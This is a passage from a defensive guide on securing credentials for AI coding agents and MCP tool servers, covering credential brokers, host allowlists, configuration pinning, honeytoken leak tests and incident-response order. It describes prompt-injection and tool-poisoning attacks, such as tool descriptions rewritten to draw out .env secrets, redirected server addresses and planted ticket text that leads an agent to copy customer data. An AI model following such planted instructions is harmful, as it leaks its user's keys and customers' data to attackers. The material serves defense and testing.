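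| A file under the developer's account | The agent, or any program she runs | The real key, after one edit |
| The broker's own record, under another account or on another machine | The broker's administrator | No key |

The middle row matters for anyone who runs a broker on a laptop. Mitiga's malicious package and the agents in Forever Security's tests both edited files under the user's own account. A broker offers little protection against either attack if its rules are in a file that account can edit.

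Anthropic's vault ties each MCP credential to one server address, which nobody can change. A customer who wants a different address has to archive the credential and create a new one. If an attacker changes the address in the agent's settings, no credential matches the new address, and the service connects without one. Anthropic also locks the address to which it sends refresh tokens, because an attacker could otherwise redirect those tokens without changing the server's address.

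The vault's placeholders are safe only if the customer lists the permitted hosts. Customers can instead choose "unrestricted", but Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the key can go. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, by hi120ki, reports that the default policy allows every destination. With both settings open, a planted instruction could get the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker's address, and the service would replace it with the real key on the way. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the permitted hosts.

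Even a list of permitted destinations can let a key reach the wrong server. A rule that names a host permits every address on it, so if the delivery company shares a host with other customers' tool servers, one of those servers could receive the key. A permitted server can also redirect a request to a different host. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to check each redirect's target as strictly as the original address, or not to follow redirects automatically. That advice concerns a different attack, in which a malicious server directs a client to a company's internal systems, but a broker needs the same check before it sends a key.

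GitHub's design protects the model provider's token in a similar way. If someone changed the address for model requests inside the agent's container, the agent would bypass the API proxy, and its requests would carry no token. The firewall should also block them unless the new address is on its allowlist.

### Harmful requests that the broker accepts

Separation hides the key from a manipulated agent, but the agent can still use the access that the key provides. If the shop put both its database and its ticket tracker behind a broker, the agent could copy customers' names from the database into a ticket. The broker would add the credentials to both requests because they go to permitted addresses and ask for permitted operations, which would make it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

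An attacker who controls only the agent has less freedom than one who has stolen the credential itself, because they must go through the broker, which limits what they can do and records it. Whatever the agent uses to identify itself to the broker is also a credential, so it should expire with the session.

GitHub expects this kind of misuse and gives the example of an agent that has no secrets but floods a repository with pointless issues. Its agents can read from GitHub while they work, but the system holds back everything they try to write until they have stopped. Fixed checks then discard any kind of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove web addresses and secrets from the text. No model makes these decisions, so a persuasive instruction has no effect on them.

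The checks can't catch every harmful change. Three pull requests may be within the limit and each contain a backdoor, and a filter that looks for secrets may miss a list of customers. Delaying pull requests until the agent has stopped also prevents it from watching the tests run and fixing what fails in the same session. This hardly matters for the shop's nightly report, but the developer would probably find it frustrating in her daily work.

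### Delay, cost and a single point of failure

A broker adds a network connection and a lookup to each tool call. Neither Anthropic nor GitHub says how long this takes, but a connection within a data centre usually takes milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to answer, so delay is rarely a good reason to do without a broker. Anthropic reports that after the redesign, the typical wait for an agent's first output fell by about 60% and the 95th percentile wait fell by more than 90%. These gains came from letting the model begin without waiting for a container to start, so they don't show that the proxy is fast.

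A broker takes work to set up and maintain. Someone has to register each credential, list the hosts allowed to receive it, and find another solution for programs that can't use placeholders. Mistakes tend to look like failed logins. According to Anthropic, if an outside service receives the placeholder instead of the credential, either its host isn't on the list or the customer has turned off replacement in that part of the request.

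A broker is also a single point of failure, because every tool that needs a credential stops working if the broker does. The team should accept such an outage rather than have a fallback that gives the agent the real key, since an attacker could then get the key by causing an outage. An attacker who takes over the broker gets every credential in it. GitHub's design depends on its three trusted containers, and GitHub does not consider attacks that use compromised hardware or side channels (indirect signals such as timing). It limits the damage somewhat by keeping the model provider's token and the tool servers' credentials in separate containers.

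Without a broker, though, the same keys are on every laptop and in every automated job, where more people and programs can reach them. A broker also makes a stolen key quicker to replace. In Anthropic's vault, the customer changes the key once, and running sessions switch to the new one without restarting, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

For the shop, the nightly job is the best place to start, because nobody is there to refuse a suspicious call. On her laptop, the developer could get much of the benefit without buying anything. She could run the agent in a container that has the project's code but not the .env file or her home directory, and run the database and parcel servers outside it. The client's own tokens for the model provider, the ticket tracker and the code host would still be in the container, so they would need a proxy or at least narrow permissions.

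## Testing the arrangement and responding to a changed configuration

Even after the developer has pinned her configuration, narrowed her keys' permissions and moved her agent into a container, a forgotten folder or a field that the pin doesn't cover could still expose a credential. Her daily work might never reveal this, but she can test for it by replacing the real credentials with decoys and then changing her configuration the way an attacker would.

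### Decoys that open nothing

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks real but grants no access, and it raises an alarm when someone uses it. A team can make its own, such as a database account that has no permissions and triggers an email at every login. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also describes ready-made honeytokens from the company Thinkst, called Canarytokens, and suggests planting fake Amazon cloud keys and tool server entries.

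The alarm goes off only when someone tries to use a decoy credential, so it won't reveal that the agent sent one to a server where nobody tried it. A test therefore also needs a receiver, a server that stands in for the attacker's and logs everything it receives. *mcpbait*, a test program on the Python package site PyPI, acts as the malicious tool server itself. If the agent passes it the decoy as an ordinary argument, the decoy appears in the program's log.

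Each location should have a different decoy, so that a value in the receiver's log identifies the file or variable it came from. The team should also search the log for encoded copies, because a model can encode a secret before sending it. The decoys and their file names should look genuine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

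The tests should run on a spare machine or in a container, with outgoing traffic limited to the receiver and the model provider. The agent still needs a working key for the model, so that key should have its own small spending limit.

### Changing one thing at a time

The team first runs some ordinary requests with the configuration unchanged, to check that the agent completes them and no decoy leaves. It then makes four changes, one at a time:

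1. Description: the team rewrites the ticket search tool's description so that the contents of the .env file look like a required input.
2. Parameter list: it leaves the description alone and adds an unused parameter whose name refers to earlier tool results. Another tool has already printed a decoy in the same session.
3. Server address: it replaces the address of the code host's server with the receiver's.
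4. Approved launch command: it keeps the database server's name but changes the command, so that the client starts a harmless program that sends one decoy to the receiver.

For each change, the team records whether the client, the monitoring software or a person detected it, and whether a decoy credential reached the receiver. The team then checks the credential inventory to see what the real credential would have given access to. After each trial, it restores the configuration and starts a new session.

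One working control can hide a fault in the next. If the client refuses a changed tool description, the model never reads it, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have followed it. Each change therefore needs two tests, one with pinning on and one after the tester has approved the change, as a tired user might.

The results for the online shop might look like this (the numbers are invented):

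| Change | Did the client refuse it? | Decoy left once the tester approved the change | What the real credential would have opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | 0 of 20 trials | Every table in the database |
| Parameter list | No | 3 of 20 trials | Every table in the database |
| Server address | Yes | 3 of 3 trials | 40 repositories, to read and change |
| Launch command | Yes | 3 of 3 trials | Everything the developer's account can read |

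The second row shows a fault in the pin, which evidently covers the description but not the parameters. The third row shows that once someone approves a false address, nothing else protects the code-host key.

### Reading the results

The last two changes need few trials because the client follows fixed rules that don't depend on the model's output. Those trials should cover different situations, such as a folder the user already trusts, a new folder and scripted mode, since Claude Code doesn't show the same prompts in all of them.

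The first two changes depend on the model, which may respond differently each time. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 14%, 20 trials would still pass without a leak about 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 13.9% for 20 trials, 3.0% for 100 and 1.0% for 300. Even a rate of 1% per request adds up. If the developer searches for tickets five times a day, the chance of at least one leak in 20 working days is 63%.

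These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. Repeating one request twenty times tests only that request, so the team should vary the requests. The team also tests only its own wording of the tool description, and an attacker who refines a description against the same model may succeed much more often. Whoever counts the leaks should use the receiver's log. Ahmed and Abbas found that their own experiment had mistakenly graded leaks by whether the tool was malicious.

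A single leak proves that an attack can work. Three leaks in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but the team has to fix the problem even at the low end of that range.

The test should be run again after an update to the client or the model, since a new model may comply where the old one didn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that small changes in wording can alter the results of such evaluations, and they recommend repeating them throughout an agent's life. The team should record the model, the client version and the date with every result. If it sees no leaks in 20 trials before an update and three in 20 afterwards, the update may not be the cause. Even if the leak rate hadn't changed, three leaks in 40 trials would all fall in the second 20 about 12% of the time.

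### Which control stops which attack

The table below takes six attacks on the online shop and considers each control by itself, correctly set up.

| Attack | Pinning | Narrow scope | Short life | Tokens tied to holder and service | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker's server changes a tool definition to draw out the database password | Prevents: the client holds back the new definition | Limits: the password opens one view, not every table | Limits: a password that changes daily is soon useless | Nothing: the database accepts the password from anyone | Prevents: the agent can't read the password |
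| A merged commit redirects the ticket tracker's traffic | Prevents: the address no longer matches | Limits: the token can only read tickets | Limits: the last captured token expires within an hour of the repair | Prevents: the tracker rejects a proof signed for another address | Prevents: the broker compares the address with its own record |
| A merged commit redirects the code host's traffic | Prevents: the address no longer matches | Limits: the key opens one repository, not 40 | Limits: the key lasts 90 days, not a year | Nothing: a static key has no audience or private key | Prevents: the broker compares the address with its own record |
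| A merged commit changes the database server's launch command | Prevents: the command no longer matches | Limits: each credential the program finds opens less | Limits: copied tokens expire, but the program can copy new ones | Limits: the program can use a key in secure hardware but can't take it away | Limits: the program can't read the keys but can send requests |
| A package she installs rewrites her settings | Nothing, if the package can also rewrite the hashes | Limits: each credential opens less | Limits, but only once she has removed the package's hook | Limits: the package can't take a key out of secure hardware | Limits, if the broker runs under another account |
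| A planted instruction in a ticket gets the agent to copy customers' names into another ticket | Nothing: no configuration changed | Limits: a view without names leaves less to copy | Nothing: the calls take seconds | Nothing: the real client makes the calls | Nothing: it permits both calls |

Narrow scope is the only control that helps against all six attacks, though it doesn't fully prevent any of them. Pinning prevents the first four if the developer rejects the change when the client shows it to her, but it doesn't protect against a definition that was already malicious when she approved it. The protection in the tracker's row is mostly unavailable for now because the Model Context Protocol doesn't yet support key-bound access tokens for tool calls. A small team should therefore start with scope and pinning, then put a broker in front of the credentials that give the most access.

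Short-lived credentials offer the least protection against an attacker who acts quickly. In an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports that the malware ran inside TanStack's own release job and needed no stored key, because it used the job's short-lived identity token to get permission to publish.

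The malicious package row is the hardest to improve. Infinum, a software company, is considering a rule that its build systems reject any package published in the last 24 hours. It expects the rule would have stopped most of the infected versions, because the community usually removed them within 12 to 36 hours. By those figures, a two-day wait would be safer, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

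### Official guidance on agent credentials

In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend replacing static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and having a list of approved tools and versions. They say each agent should have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. The developer's code-host key and database password are the kind of static, long-lived secrets the agencies recommend replacing.

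The agencies go further and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out connecting an agent to the shop's customer database, however good the controls. Many companies already give agents more access than this, so the technical recommendations are more useful to them.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) applies more directly to tool configuration. It warns that approved servers can often change without being approved again, and criticises the protocol for not requiring tokens to expire or rotate. The protocol's July revision only partly addresses this criticism.

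The six agencies' further reading includes the top ten risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit that lists common software risks. The National Security Agency also draws on OWASP's rules for web sessions, and advises tying each message cryptographically to its time and context so that nobody can replay it. A DPoP proof protects a request in a similar way.

Unused agents also need attention. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists lingering access as a risk when an organisation fails to shut an agent down properly. *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* (Budde, 2026) recommends a separate, narrow credential for each tool. This makes an agent easier to retire and lets the team revoke a stolen credential without disabling the other tools.

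### Signs of a changed configuration

Mitiga advises teams to watch for edits to .claude.json and project settings files, new proxies on the user's machine, changed server addresses and unexpected token renewals. Claude Code itself writes to .claude.json, for example when a user trusts a folder, so an alarm for every edit would soon be useless. It is better to check only the server addresses, launch commands, hooks and trusted folders for changes, and to record which program made each edit.

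A server address that points to the user's own machine is worth checking if the approved address was on the internet. The local server may be a legitimate gateway or a developer's test server, so the team needs a list of those it has approved. The National Security Agency recommends scanning the network regularly for unauthorised tool servers and comparing each scan with the last, because servers can change ports.

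Defenders can search tool definitions for parameter names that refer to the conversation, the environment or earlier results. A new parameter in a familiar tool is a stronger sign of tampering than an odd name alone. Beretta and colleagues also asked a language model to look for malicious definitions. It flagged several of their examples, but they present this as a demonstration, not a finished defence.

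To investigate any of these signs, the team needs a record of what the agent did. The National Security Agency recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The team can keep passwords out of this log by replacing known secrets with a fingerprint before writing each entry. The log should be stored where the agent can't read or change it.

Decoys are also useful outside tests. *Articles on Deception* suggests a decoy tool server entry, which can reveal both that an intruder has reached the machine and what they want. The entry shouldn't be active in the developer's own client, or the client may connect to it at startup and set off a false alarm.

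### Why the service's own logs may look normal

A service records which account made a request, which address it came from and what it asked for. In Mitiga's demonstration, neither the account nor the address revealed that a thief was making the requests.

The joint guidance describes the same problem for an agent that an attacker has manipulated. The agent's actions appear under a trusted identity, which delays detection. The remaining clue is whether those actions fit the user's job. A search for tickets that mention passwords might be routine for a security engineer but strange for the person who handles returns.

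Comparing the tracker's log with the log from the developer's client can show whether someone else used her token. If the tracker recorded a search at 14:10 and the client logged no call at that time, someone else probably did. This method fails if the attacker got her own agent to make the search, because then both logs contain it. It also fails if malware can edit the client's log, so the client should send its log to another machine as it works.

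### The order of response

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) is the current general guide from the US standards agency. As Tandem summarises it, the guide groups containment and eradication under "Respond", followed by "Recover". Many teams treat revoking a stolen credential as containment and do it immediately. When an attacker has changed the configuration, a different order is usually safer:

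1. Isolate the machine. Disconnect it from the network, pause automated jobs that use the same configuration, and tell colleagues not to revoke anything on their own. Copy the disk and settings files as evidence before changing them.
2. Remove whatever rewrites the settings, such as a hook, a startup service or a malicious package. If an attacker's program ran on the machine, reinstalling the system is safer than trying to find every trace.
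3. Restore the known configuration from a reviewed commit or the pinned versions, including the list of trusted folders. Last night's backup may already contain the change.
4. Revoke and reissue the credentials from a clean machine. This means every credential the agent's process could read, not just the one that the team saw leave. Then check that the old ones no longer work.
5. Review what the thief accessed, from the earliest possible date of the change until revocation. Look for exported data, new keys or accounts, and pushed branches. If the exported data contains further credentials, replace those too.

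Tokens are reissued after the repair because a redirected client would send the new token to the attacker, as in Mitiga's repeated captures. Mini Shai-Hulud, malware from May 2026 that Infinum analysed, added another reason to wait. It spread through more than 170 open-source packages, including TanStack's, and collected cloud keys, SSH keys and agents' settings files, including .claude.json. It also installed a program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the owner's home directory if the token had been revoked.

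Infinum first warned all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs. It then used its device-management system to search every laptop at once for traces of the malware. It found none, so it never needed the rest of its plan, which was to isolate affected machines, copy their disks and only then replace the credentials. The case for this order therefore rests on the malware's code rather than on a completed recovery.

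BeyondMachines' *TanStack npm Packages Compromised in "Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Attack* similarly advises stopping the monitoring program and removing the hooks from the .claude and .vscode folders before replacing any credentials. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware had copied itself into those folders. The SANS Internet Storm Center also recommends isolating and cleaning the machine first for a later npm attack, in August 2026, in which revocation was also a trigger. One version of that attack ran without anyone installing a package, so a list of installed packages wouldn't identify every affected machine.

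### When to revoke first

Revoking and reissuing a token are separate steps, although people usually do them together. If the developer revokes her tracker token and doesn't sign in again, a proxy has no new token to capture. In a simple redirection, she can therefore safely revoke the token early, as long as she waits to sign in until the configuration is clean. The tool won't work in the meantime.

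Revocation should come first when no attacker's program has run on the machine. If the ticket tracker's server obtained the database password through a poisoned tool definition, no malicious program on the laptop will react when the password changes. The developer can disconnect the server and change the password within minutes.

Revocation should also come first when a thief is using the credential and the damage is worse than losing the files on one laptop. A thief with the shop's payment key could issue refunds every minute, while the developer might lose a day's work to a wiped home directory if she has a recent backup. She should still disconnect the laptop before revoking the key if she can do so without delay. Disconnecting doesn't guarantee that the files are safe, since a lost connection could trigger other malware.

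The team may also be unable to reach the machine, for example because it belongs to a travelling contractor. Rescana reports that Mini Shai-Hulud's monitoring program stopped by itself after 24 hours, but waiting that long would give the thief another day with the token. Unless the token gives access to very little, the team should revoke it and accept the risk to the machine.
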